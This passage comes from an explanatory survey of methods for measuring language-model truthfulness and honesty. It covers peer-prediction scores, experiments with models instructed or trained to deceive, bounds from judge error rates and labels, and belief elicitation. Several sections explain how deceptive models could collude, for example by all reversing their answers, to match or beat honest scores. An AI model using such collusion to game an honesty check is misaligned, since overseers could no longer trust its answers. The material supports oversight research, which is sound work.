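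Testing the method on a benchmark can give false reassurance, because people can usually already tell what is true in a labeled benchmark. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that these techniques may fail where a false human belief is both consistent and prominent, and such beliefs are hard to find in a test that humans wrote and graded. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a search for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method tracked something other than lawbreaking, its reports could look normal until a violation caused serious harm. Their tests didn't include models that deliberately interfere with the search, and such interference could make the failure even harder to notice.

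## Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

**Peer prediction** rewards each answer for how well it helps predict someone else's. The methods so far take a model's answers as given, while this reward is meant to change them. Internal coherence maximization also looks for answers that predict one another, but it uses predictability to choose labels rather than to set a reward. Peer prediction comes from economists who wanted honest reviews of products, papers and grant proposals when nobody could check the reviews.

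### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme, paying reviewers when they agree, can reward them for lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are good, 85% of buyers like a good product, and 45% like a bad one. A buyer who dislikes her purchase can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If she is paid for agreeing with that buyer, her expected pay is higher if she says she liked it too.

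Their method instead uses her report to forecast the next one, and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. After a bad review, the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next buyer will like the product, and after a good review, 71%. Her payment is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. Since she believes the chance is 54%, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. (A fixed bonus can make the payments positive.) Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their report while everyone else stays honest.

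Whoever runs this system has to know the percentages in advance. Drazen Prelec's **Bayesian truth serum**, also from 2004, avoids this by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes the payments. People earn more for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that is more common than others predicted. If 40% of people say yes and a randomly chosen respondent predicted 25%, someone who said yes earns log(0.40/0.25). Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many respondents who share a prior. It doesn't assume that the question has a correct answer, so "honest" here means reporting one's own opinion, which may be false.

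### A score for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. The models under evaluation, called participants, take turns in two roles. The **source** is the model whose answer earns the score, and the **target** is the model whose answer needs predicting. A separate model, the **expert**, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The source earns

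log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. The expert earns the sum of the same two logarithms, which gives it a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

Suppose two models answer a set of yes/no questions, and their honest answers combine in these proportions:

| | Target says yes | Target says no |
|---|---|---|
| Source says yes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
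| Source says no | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An expert that predicts from this table initially gives a 70% probability that the target will say yes. If the source says yes, the probability rises to 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%. If the target then says yes, the source scores log₂(0.857/0.7), or 0.29 bits. When both say no, the source scores 1.15 bits, because "no" is rarer. When they disagree, it scores −1.07 bits. Weighting these scores by the proportions in the table gives an average of 0.19 bits, which is the **mutual information** between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

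If the source starts reversing its answers while nothing else changes, its average score falls to −0.71 bits. If it says yes to everything, the average is −0.12 bits. The score therefore penalizes uninformative answers as well as lies.

### Two theorems and their premises

The first theorem assumes a shared prior, which means that all participants and experts agree in advance on how likely each combination of honest answers is. If each model tries to maximize its own score, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected score. The proof relies on the fact that altering an answer can't add information about the target. (The theorem also covers experts' scores, but that part is wrong. Experts would do best if every participant always gave the same answer, which is perfectly predictable.)

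The theorem also assumes that a participant's only private information about the others is its own answer. Language models may know more, such as that other models repeat a popular myth they themselves know is false. In the example above, a source that believes the answer is no, but has learned that the target will say yes, earns 0.29 bits by saying yes and loses 1.07 bits by honestly saying no. Miller and colleagues discuss the same problem with an economist who has some idea what the computer scientists on a review panel will think. They suggest asking her separately for her view from each discipline's perspective.

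The second theorem drops the shared prior and requires large, varied pools instead. It assumes that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from one population, and that they differ only within fixed limits. It also changes the score slightly, by averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honest reporting is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, with probability 1 − δ. This holds if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

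(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

Here *I* limits how strongly one answer can predict another, *L* limits how far two priors can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. If *I* and *L* are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a question with four options requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters requires about 1.6 million of each. Even these figures may be too low, because one step of the proof requires numbers that grow with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. Qiu and colleagues used only a handful of participants and experts in their experiments, so this guarantee can't explain their results. Models also share training data and make correlated errors, so their priors are unlikely to be independent.

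### When everyone reverses their answers

Both theorems show only that a participant can't gain much by deviating *alone*. Suppose instead that both models in the example reverse every answer, and that the expert knows this. They now both say "no" 60% of the time and both say "yes" 20% of the time. The expert gives "no" a probability of 70%, which rises to 86% once the source has said "no". These are the earlier numbers with "yes" and "no" swapped, so the average score is still 0.19 bits. Any recoding that the expert can undo also leaves the average score unchanged, because it preserves all the information.

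No payment rule can fix this without information about the prior. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove this with pairs of situations that produce the same reports and beliefs. For yes/no questions, suppose the honest answer is usually yes in one world and usually no in its mirror image. Liars in the first world look exactly like honest people in the second, so any rule must pay them the same. Likewise, it must pay liars in the second world the same as honest people in the first. If honesty always paid more than lying, honest people in the first world would earn more than liars there, and therefore more than honest people in the second. By the same reasoning, honest people in the second world would earn more than honest people in the first, which is a contradiction.

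This collusion is another form of the mirror solution from the three-judge problem. Kong and Schoenebeck consider it unnatural and risky for people because it requires extreme coordination. Their argument is less reassuring about copies of one model, which could all settle on the same policy without communicating.

### Could a language model's prior break the tie?

A real expert is a language model whose own expectations could favor honesty. It was trained on text in which words mostly have their usual meanings, so an honest explanation of a chemical reaction should help it predict another honest explanation, while an unfamiliar code might not. Independent lies may also have less in common than honest answers. Two models that each invent an opening date for a bridge will probably give different dates.

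The expert's expectations can also favor lying. Suppose both models reverse their answers but the expert still uses the table for honest answers. Both models now say no in 60% of cases, and the source receives 1.15 bits each time because the expert finds this surprising. The average reward is 0.54 bits, nearly three times the average for honest answers. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that, in general, a scheme of this form can't guarantee that honesty gets the highest reward unless it adjusts its forecasts to the strategy people are using.

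In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the expert saw the source's and target's answers to three earlier questions before making its prediction. The expert might learn a simple code from those examples, which would restore the tie. An overseer would have to test a particular expert on models whose honesty is already known to find out whether it favors honesty.

### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues first used the score for training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Separately, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. They then trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

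This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers had a model judge the quality of each answer directly and used its verdicts for the same kind of training. The peer prediction reward worked better than both a judge of the same tiny size and one with 7 billion parameters. The questions came from 85 subject areas, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

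This is an impressive result for such a weak expert, but three of the four participants answered honestly, so the reward came from a mostly honest group. The experiment shows that such a group can help correct a deceptive model, but not that a group of deceptive models would become honest by training on one another's answers.

### Small experts and large participants

The researchers also tested whether the score could tell honest participants from deceptive ones without retraining. The participants were copies of one model, instructed to answer either honestly or deceptively. Across the tests, this model had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the expert had 0.135 to 7 billion. The score separated the two groups better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. A model acting as judge did worse than guessing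 when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who already knows the answer learns little from a witness, but one who can't work it out has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more damage.

The pattern is less tidy in another of their tests, which paired one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model. This table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, where guessing would give 50%:

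| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 72% | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 67% |

The small experts did well, but one of the best results came from an expert larger than the participants. With the 3B expert, the deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B usually scored higher than the honest one.

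The score was worse at predicting whether individual answers were correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert, −0.04 with a 3B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, compared with 0.24 for a 7B judge. The researchers point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why some are negative. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

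### When deceivers are in the majority

Another experiment varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceptive answers scored higher when there were two or three. This may be the same effect as in the reversed-answer example, where an expert that assigns high probability to the truth assigns low probability to matching lies. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceivers, and results were mixed with three.

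To check whether the score merely rewards resemblance to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used three different model families with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They again found that weaker experts detected deception better.

In most of these tests, the deceptive participants were following instructions to give false but convincing answers, and a further step removed any admissions that the answers were false. The researchers also tested MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through training on human feedback, with similar results. But none of these models was trying to coordinate with others or raise its peer prediction score, so the tests provide little evidence about deliberate collusion. The researchers say their theorems don't cover collusion and call it a challenging open problem.

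### Incentives and identification

Whether the score gives a model a reason to be honest is a separate question from whether it shows that a given model is honest. Giving a model a reason to be honest requires that the reward shape the model's behavior, either in training or because the model tries to maximize its score. It also requires the theorems' conditions on priors, honest reporting by the other participants, and no collusion.

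The reward must also outweigh whatever the model gains by lying. In the example, a source that lies alone loses an average of 0.90 bits per answer. Miller and colleagues show that multiplying all payments by a large enough number can overcome a conflict of interest of known size. To do the same for a model, an overseer has to assume an upper limit on how much the model gains by giving a false answer.

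The second claim requires an assumption about how scores relate to honesty in the models under test, because scores alone can't identify honesty. Suppose a source's answers are unrelated to the target's, so its average score is zero. The source might be an honest model that doesn't know the answers, or a dishonest one that knows them and answers at random. If both say yes equally often, we can't tell them apart from their answers. A high score is just as ambiguous, since two models can get one by sharing knowledge, sharing a sincere misconception, or both reversing their answers.

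Qiu and colleagues note that their theory alone gives reason to expect the evaluation to work only for models trained on the score. Their evidence that it also works for other models comes from experiments in which they already knew which participants were deceptive. They recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. Training on the score doesn't remove the need for such checks, because an overseer who knows that the reward favors honesty still doesn't know whether training made the model honest. To deal with suspicious ratings, Miller and colleagues suggested, among other things, hiring an outside expert to evaluate the product, which amounts to paying for a label.

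## How validation labels narrow the bounds

An overseer can often check some of a model's answers, even if not all of them. Suppose experts check 200 of a model's 1,000 answers and find that 160 are true. How much we can infer about the other 800 depends on how the experts chose the 200.

If the overseer doesn't know how the experts chose the 200 answers they labeled, the other 800 could all be false or all be true, so the model's truthfulness is between 16% and 96%. The width of this range equals the share of answers without labels, just as the width of Manski's interval equaled the share of people the interviewers couldn't find. If the experts chose the 200 at random, truthfulness is about 80%, plus or minus 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The overseer would need labels for 880 of the 1,000 answers to get a range that narrow without knowing how the experts chose.

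### Labels that are missing for a reason

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer ratings, which people are more likely to leave after a very good or very bad experience. To correct for this, the paper uses a language model to assess every case, with or without a rating. The assessment doesn't have to be accurate, but the method assumes that, among cases with the same true outcome, it is unrelated to whether the rating is missing.

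We can apply this to the 1,000 answers by adding a judge that grades all of them. Suppose that, among the 200 with labels, it approves 144 of the 160 true answers (90%) and 8 of the 40 false ones (20%). Among the other 800, it approves 440, or 55%. Under the assumption, the judge's approval rates for true and false answers are the same in both groups. If *t* is the share of the 800 that are true, then

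0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) = 0.55,

which gives *t* = 0.5. So 400 of the 800 are true, and the model's truthfulness is 56%. The experts had checked 29% of the true answers but only 9% of the false ones, which made the model look much better than it was.

The calculation gives a single value because the judge approves different shares of true and false answers. If the shares were equal, the range would still be 16% to 96%. With more than two possible outcomes, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a yes/no assessment generally can't determine the exact average, but it can narrow the range.

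The overseer can't test the assumption on these data, and it could easily fail. Suppose the experts tend to skip long, elaborate answers, and the judge tends to approve them. The unchecked false answers would then be longer than the checked ones, and the judge might approve 40% of them instead of 20%. In that case only 240 of the 800 are true, and truthfulness is 40%.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also show how to calculate a range when the assumption is only roughly right. Suppose that, among equally truthful answers, the judge's verdict can raise or lower the odds that an answer goes unchecked by a factor of up to 1.5. The range for truthfulness is then 48% to 63%. With a factor of 2, it is 38% to 67%.

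The test used 3,300 customer service conversations that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing customers decided which ratings would be missing. On average, the range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide without any assessments and 0.23 points wide with them. Factual questions asked from an outsider's point of view, such as whether the issue was resolved, worked best. Prompts that imitated a particular customer were more likely to capture traits that also affected whether the customer left a rating. The results are encouraging, but the simulation may have missed some of the reasons real customers don't leave ratings.

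### Lower limits on a judge's accuracy

Sometimes the labels show how accurate the judge is but don't cover any of the model's answers. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer proved that the judge's verdicts alone don't identify truthfulness, and they use such labels to bound it. Their method needs lower limits on the judge's **sensitivity**, the share of true answers it approves, and its **specificity**, the share of false answers it rejects.

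Let θ be the model's truthfulness and *w* the share of answers the judge approves. If sensitivity is at least *a*, the approved answers include at least *a*θ true ones, so *w* ≥ *a*θ. If specificity is at least *b*, the rejected answers include at least *b*(1 − θ) false ones, so 1 − *w* ≥ *b*(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *w*/*a*.

These bounds are sharp for a single judge that gives yes/no verdicts. The upper bound is reached if the judge approves exactly a share *a* of the true answers and none of the false ones. The lower bound is reached if the judge approves every true answer and rejects exactly a share *b* of the false ones.

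Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply the method to 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had labeled toxic or not, so θ is now the share of toxic responses, which is 65% according to the experts' labels. The three judges (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) are very old, so we can infer little about current models from their accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same for any judge.

| Judge | Share flagged as toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
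|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391 to 0.730 |
| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156 to 0.789 |

The toxic share must satisfy all three pairs of bounds, so it lies between 0.497 and 0.707. GPT-4 alone gives the same range, so adding the two weaker judges didn't narrow it. Looking at which judges agreed on which responses didn't narrow it either.

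An analyst who had recorded only how many judges flagged each response would have obtained a range nearly twice as wide, because the analyst could not give GPT-4's verdicts more weight than Claude-2's. The average judge flagged 43.9% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.601 and a specificity of 0.861, and these averages give a range of 0.348 to 0.731.

These figures use the measured rates as exact lower limits, although the rates come from a sample of 650 toxic and 350 non-toxic responses. To allow for sampling error, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer replace all six rates with lower confidence limits that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. GPT-4's limits become 0.755 and 0.823, and the range widens to 0.468–0.744. They note that a fully rigorous version would also measure the judges' error rates and the share of flagged responses on separate data.

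### When the error rates are exact

Lower limits leave open the possibility that the judge is better than they suggest. If the overseer knows the rates exactly, the toxic share has a single value. The judge flags a share *a* of the toxic responses and 1 − *b* of the others, so *w* = *a*θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ), and therefore

θ = (*w* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 to correct for errors in screening tests. For GPT-4 it gives 0.433/0.666 = 0.65, which necessarily matches the experts' figure because the error rates come from the same 1,000 responses. In practice, an overseer would measure the rates on one set of answers and apply them to another.

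Knowing the rates approximately also narrows the bounds. If the overseer knew that GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity were each within four percentage points of the measured values, the overseer could place the toxic share between 0.59 and 0.71.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for language model judges because raw approval rates can be too high or too low. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 approves 30% of a model's answers even if none are true, and only 90% if all of them are. Its approval rate is therefore too high for models that are less than 75% truthful and too low for models that are more truthful than that.

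The correction can fail badly when *a* + *b* − 1 is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error. It also fails when there are too few labels to measure the rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products existed. On one catalog, only three labels were for products that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged none, so the formula can't give a defect rate above zero.

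Less extreme cases can still be inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Bounds from weak labels

Overseers may also have **weak labels**, which are easily obtained signals related to the truth, such as keyword matches, crowdworkers' opinions or another model's guesses. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity et al., 2023) shows how to use them to bound a classifier's accuracy. The overseer needs to know how the weak labels relate to the truth and to the classifier's answers, but doesn't need to see those answers paired with true labels.

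Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims, half of which are true, and calls half of them true. Its accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%, which is the worst case for the Fréchet bounds. Now suppose a web search finds support for half of the claims, and earlier fact-checking has shown that 90% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported claims are true. The model calls 90% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones true.

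The overseer can now apply the Fréchet bounds to each group separately. Among supported claims, accuracy is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80%, and it could be 100%. The range is the same for unsupported claims, so overall accuracy is between 80% and 100%. The fact-checkers didn't need to see the model's answers, so the overseer can reuse their labels for every new model.

The width of the range depends on how closely the weak labels track the truth and the model's answers. If search results determined the truth exactly, the range would shrink to a single value. If they were unrelated to both the truth and the model's answers, they would not narrow the range at all. The range is also only correct if the shares of true claims found in earlier fact-checking still hold. If only 80% of supported claims are true, and 20% of unsupported ones, accuracy is between 70% and 90%. Maia Polo and colleagues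 prove that, in general, an error in these shares moves the bounds by at most a constant times the error.

On a dataset of news articles with four topics, the bounds on a classifier's accuracy were 46% to 95%, and its actual accuracy was 80%. On a task with nine categories, the bounds were 54% to 78% and the actual accuracy was 72%. The researchers computed these bounds by using true labels to measure how the weak labels relate to the truth. When they instead estimated this relationship with Snorkel, a program that models the weak labels' errors, the bounds for the classifiers they tested were 42% to 90% (actual accuracy 76%) and 36% to 70% (actual accuracy 56%). Snorkel needed no true labels for individual examples, but the researchers gave it the base rate, and its modeling assumptions could fail on other data.

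### How many labels a judge can save

The most straightforward use of a judge is to stretch a random sample of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed **prediction-powered inference** for this purpose in 2023. The overseer takes the judge's approval rate on a large unlabeled set and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labeled sample:

estimate = approval rate on unlabeled answers + (share true − approval rate) on labeled answers.

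Suppose the 200 answers from the start of this section were a random sample. Since 160 of them are true, the sample suggests a truthfulness of 80%. A judge approves 128 of the 160 true answers and 8 of the 40 false ones, so it is 80% accurate on both. It therefore approves 68% of the labeled answers, which is 12 percentage points below the share that are true. If it approves 70% of 10,000 further answers, the corrected estimate of truthfulness is 70% + 12% = 82%.

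In this example, the correction makes the estimate slightly less precise than one based on the 200 labels alone. Weighting the judge's contribution according to how closely its verdicts track the labels fixes this. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the formula for the best weight, which is about 0.43 here.

| Method | Estimated truthfulness | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
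|---|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | 83% | ±9.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 82% | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 81% | ±4.8 |

The Rogan-Gladen formula does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores that 80% of the labels were "true". Ignoring that proportion helps when it differs between the labeled sample and the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) set the labeled sample's proportion of correct answers between 30% and 70%, while about 51% of the test answers were correct. The formula's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a method that relied on the proportion was off by up to 14 points.

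With the best weight, 10,000 verdicts make 200 labels as informative as about 270. The gain is small even though the judge is right 80% of the time, because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model it is grading. It rejected 64 of the labeled answers, and half of them were true.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, even unlimited verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most

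1/(1 − ρ²).

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The factor therefore can't exceed 2, so the overseer still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a random sample and yes/no verdicts. Letting the judge give probabilities instead can help, but the limit for prediction-powered inference is still 2.

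In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor for yes/no verdicts was usually below 2, and often well below, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. It exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. These models are old, but the theorem holds for any model and judge that meet its conditions.

A better judge can save more labels. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of 20. A judge can be this much more accurate when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when a strong model grades a weak one. But overseers most need help with new models that may be better than any available judge, and for those models the judge can save at most half the labels.

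### When only the easy questions have labels

Overseers often have plenty of labels for easy questions and none for the hard ones they care about. If the easy labels show that a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, they can use the Rogan-Gladen formula on hard questions by assuming that

P(judge approves | answer true, question hard) = P(judge approves | answer true, question easy),

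and that the same holds for false answers. In other words, once the truth of the answer is fixed, difficulty makes no difference to the judge.

Suppose the judge approves 60% of the model's answers to hard questions. If it approves 90% of the true answers and rejects 90% of the false ones, the model's truthfulness on these questions is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 62.5%. If it instead approves 80% of the true answers and rejects half of the false ones, truthfulness is 33%. An overseer who assumed only that the judge approves at least 80% of the true answers and rejects at least half of the false ones would get a range of 20% to 75%.

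Error rates will probably change as questions get harder. A judge that compares each answer with its own will reject more true answers, because its own answers will be wrong more often. It will also approve any false answer that matches its own mistake.

No available test compares a judge's error rates on easy and hard questions, but several examine similar assumptions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests whether error rates measured on one model's answers hold for another's. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy was summarized as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, this was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In math, the figures were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the two subjects, using the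 same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

In the toxicity study, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also had vote counts for 28,194 unlabeled responses. They used the judges' average rates from the labeled set to conclude that at least 55.4% of these responses were toxic. In the labeled set, the three judges unanimously flagged 26% of the toxic responses and 4% of the others. If they had behaved the same way on the larger set, they would have unanimously flagged at most about 26% of it, but they flagged 44%, so their behavior must have changed. The lower bound of 55.4% still holds if the judges' average specificity was at least as high as in the labeled set, but the vote counts aren't enough to confirm that.

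Judges' overall accuracy also varies between datasets, as the three frontier judges' much worse results on comparisons about safety showed.

Probes show a similar, though smaller, drop. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be wrong. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On medical questions, probes averaged 0.62 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.56 on others. On questions about a passage, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Some transfers scored above 0.8, but an overseer would need labels to know which ones.

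There is more research on whether models *trained* on easy questions do well on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study that found easy training data work almost as well as hard data and others that found clear advantages for hard data. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, labels for easy number comparisons helped on one hard task but not on another. Even if training on easy questions consistently gave good results on hard ones, a judge's error rates could still differ between easy and hard questions.

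A direct test would need a definition of "hard" that doesn't depend on the judge. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) built one hard set from the 245 of 2,092 items on which at least one of seven judges made a mistake. Judges are bound to do worse on items selected this way, so it also built a second set by having a model rewrite items to make the better answer look worse and the worse one look better.

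In the meantime, researchers often have to make this assumption without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same point. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on data that included no pairs of human reviewers, then assumed the same rates held for those pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

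### What each kind of label buys

The table ranks truth labels by how much can be learned from them about truthfulness when their assumptions hold. It doesn't cover labels that distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and it ignores sampling error.

| Labels | What they buy | What the overseer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the model's answers to the questions of interest | A single value | The sample is random |
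| A sample chosen in an unknown way, plus a judge's verdict on every answer | A single value, if the judge treats true and false answers differently | Among equally true answers, verdicts are unrelated to which ones have labels |
| Labels on other answers that give the judge's exact error rates | A single value, if the judge is better than chance | The error rates carry over |
| Labels on other answers that give lower limits on the judge's accuracy | A range | The judge does no worse than the limits |
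| Labels that relate weak labels to the truth | A range, for any model | The relationship carries over |
| A sample chosen in an unknown way, with no judge | A range as wide as the unlabeled share | Nothing |
| Labels on easy questions only | Nothing about the hard ones | Nothing |

Of the rows that give a single value, the first needs the weakest assumption, because the overseer can satisfy it by drawing the sample at random. It can also require few labels. In the toxicity study, the cautious bounds used 1,000 labels and were 28 percentage points wide. Labeling a random sample of 50 of the same responses would have given a 95% confidence interval about 26 points wide.

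Using labels to measure a judge's error rates makes more sense when the overseer wants to reuse the labels for many later sets of answers, or when experts can't label the new answers at all. If experts can label even a few hard questions, the overseer should have them label a random sample. With fifty labels, the overseer could estimate the model's truthfulness on the hard questions to within 14 percentage points and roughly check whether the judge's error rates had carried over to those questions.

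## From truthfulness to honesty: identifying what a model believes

If experts labeled every one of a model's answers as true or false, the overseer would know exactly how truthful the model is. The overseer still wouldn't know how honest it is, because truth labels don't show what the model believes.

Suppose an overseer asks a model whether a bridge opened before 1930, and the correct answer is yes. There are four possibilities:

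| Model's belief | Model's answer | Truth label | Honest? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Yes | Honest and correct |
| Yes | No | False | No | A lie |
| No | No | False | Yes | A sincere mistake |
| No | Yes | True | No | A failed lie |

The overseer sees only the answer and the label, so a lie looks the same as a sincere mistake, as in the Great Wall example. A failed lie, in which the model tries to mislead but has its facts wrong, looks the same as an honest correct answer.

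Suppose labels show that 80 of a model's 100 yes/no answers are true. The model could be completely honest and mistaken about 20 questions, or it could believe the opposite of every answer it gave, which would make it completely dishonest and mistaken about 80. Any level of honesty in between is also possible, so the labels alone don't identify how honest the model is. The second case is far-fetched for a capable model, but to rule it out we have to assume something about what the model knows.

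Let τ be the model's truthfulness and *k* the share of questions on which its belief is true. If it has a belief about every question, the Fréchet bounds give

|τ + *k* − 1| ≤ honesty ≤ 1 − |τ − *k*|.

If τ is 80% and *k* is 95%, honesty is between 75% and 85%. Out of 100 questions, the model has false beliefs about only five, so at most five of its 20 false answers can be sincere mistakes and at least 15 are lies. Labels on the answers don't provide *k*, so the overseer has to find out what the model believes.

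### What counts as a belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes a pragmatic view of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. We usually infer beliefs from actions and desires. If a man who hates getting wet takes an umbrella, he probably expects rain. We can often guess what an animal desires, but with a language model we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. A false answer could come from a model that wants to help but is mistaken, or from one that knows the right answer and wants to mislead.

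There may be no exact belief to find. For example, someone who says she left her keycard at home may have no definite view about which room it is in.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raise further doubts about measuring beliefs. A chatbot produces only words, so there is little other behavior to compare them with. Everything in a prompt can affect the answer, so no way of asking is guaranteed to reveal what the model thinks. A probe that reads the activations can also extract accurate information that isn't a belief. In their analogy, a forecaster gets accurate stock predictions by reversing those of an uncle who is always wrong, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions or trade on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they suggest that an internal pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth,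 the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have any, but Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may help with prediction. Whether a given model keeps track of what is true is an empirical question.

A model may also have no belief about a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, distinguish claims that a model's knowledge supports, claims it contradicts, and claims it neither strongly supports nor strongly contradicts. As clear examples of the third kind, they wrote sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Across 16 open models, they found an internal signal for these claims that differed from the signals for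 both true and false ones.

A model may believe a claim, disbelieve it, or have no belief about it. A model that makes up an opening date for a bridge it knows nothing about is neither stating a belief nor contradicting one. Truth labels can therefore be poor substitutes for belief labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of the claim that Bissau is in Congo. The claim is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no view on it. A probe trained to call the claim false learns our label, which may not match anything the model believes.

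### Comparing answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark measures beliefs by asking about them when the model has no obvious reason to lie. Ren and colleagues built 1,500 examples around facts that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example goes through three steps:

1. The model gets a pressure prompt, a scenario written by a person in which a false statement would serve some goal.
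2. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes/no matter, it also gets two related questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that it has no belief.
3. A judge model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

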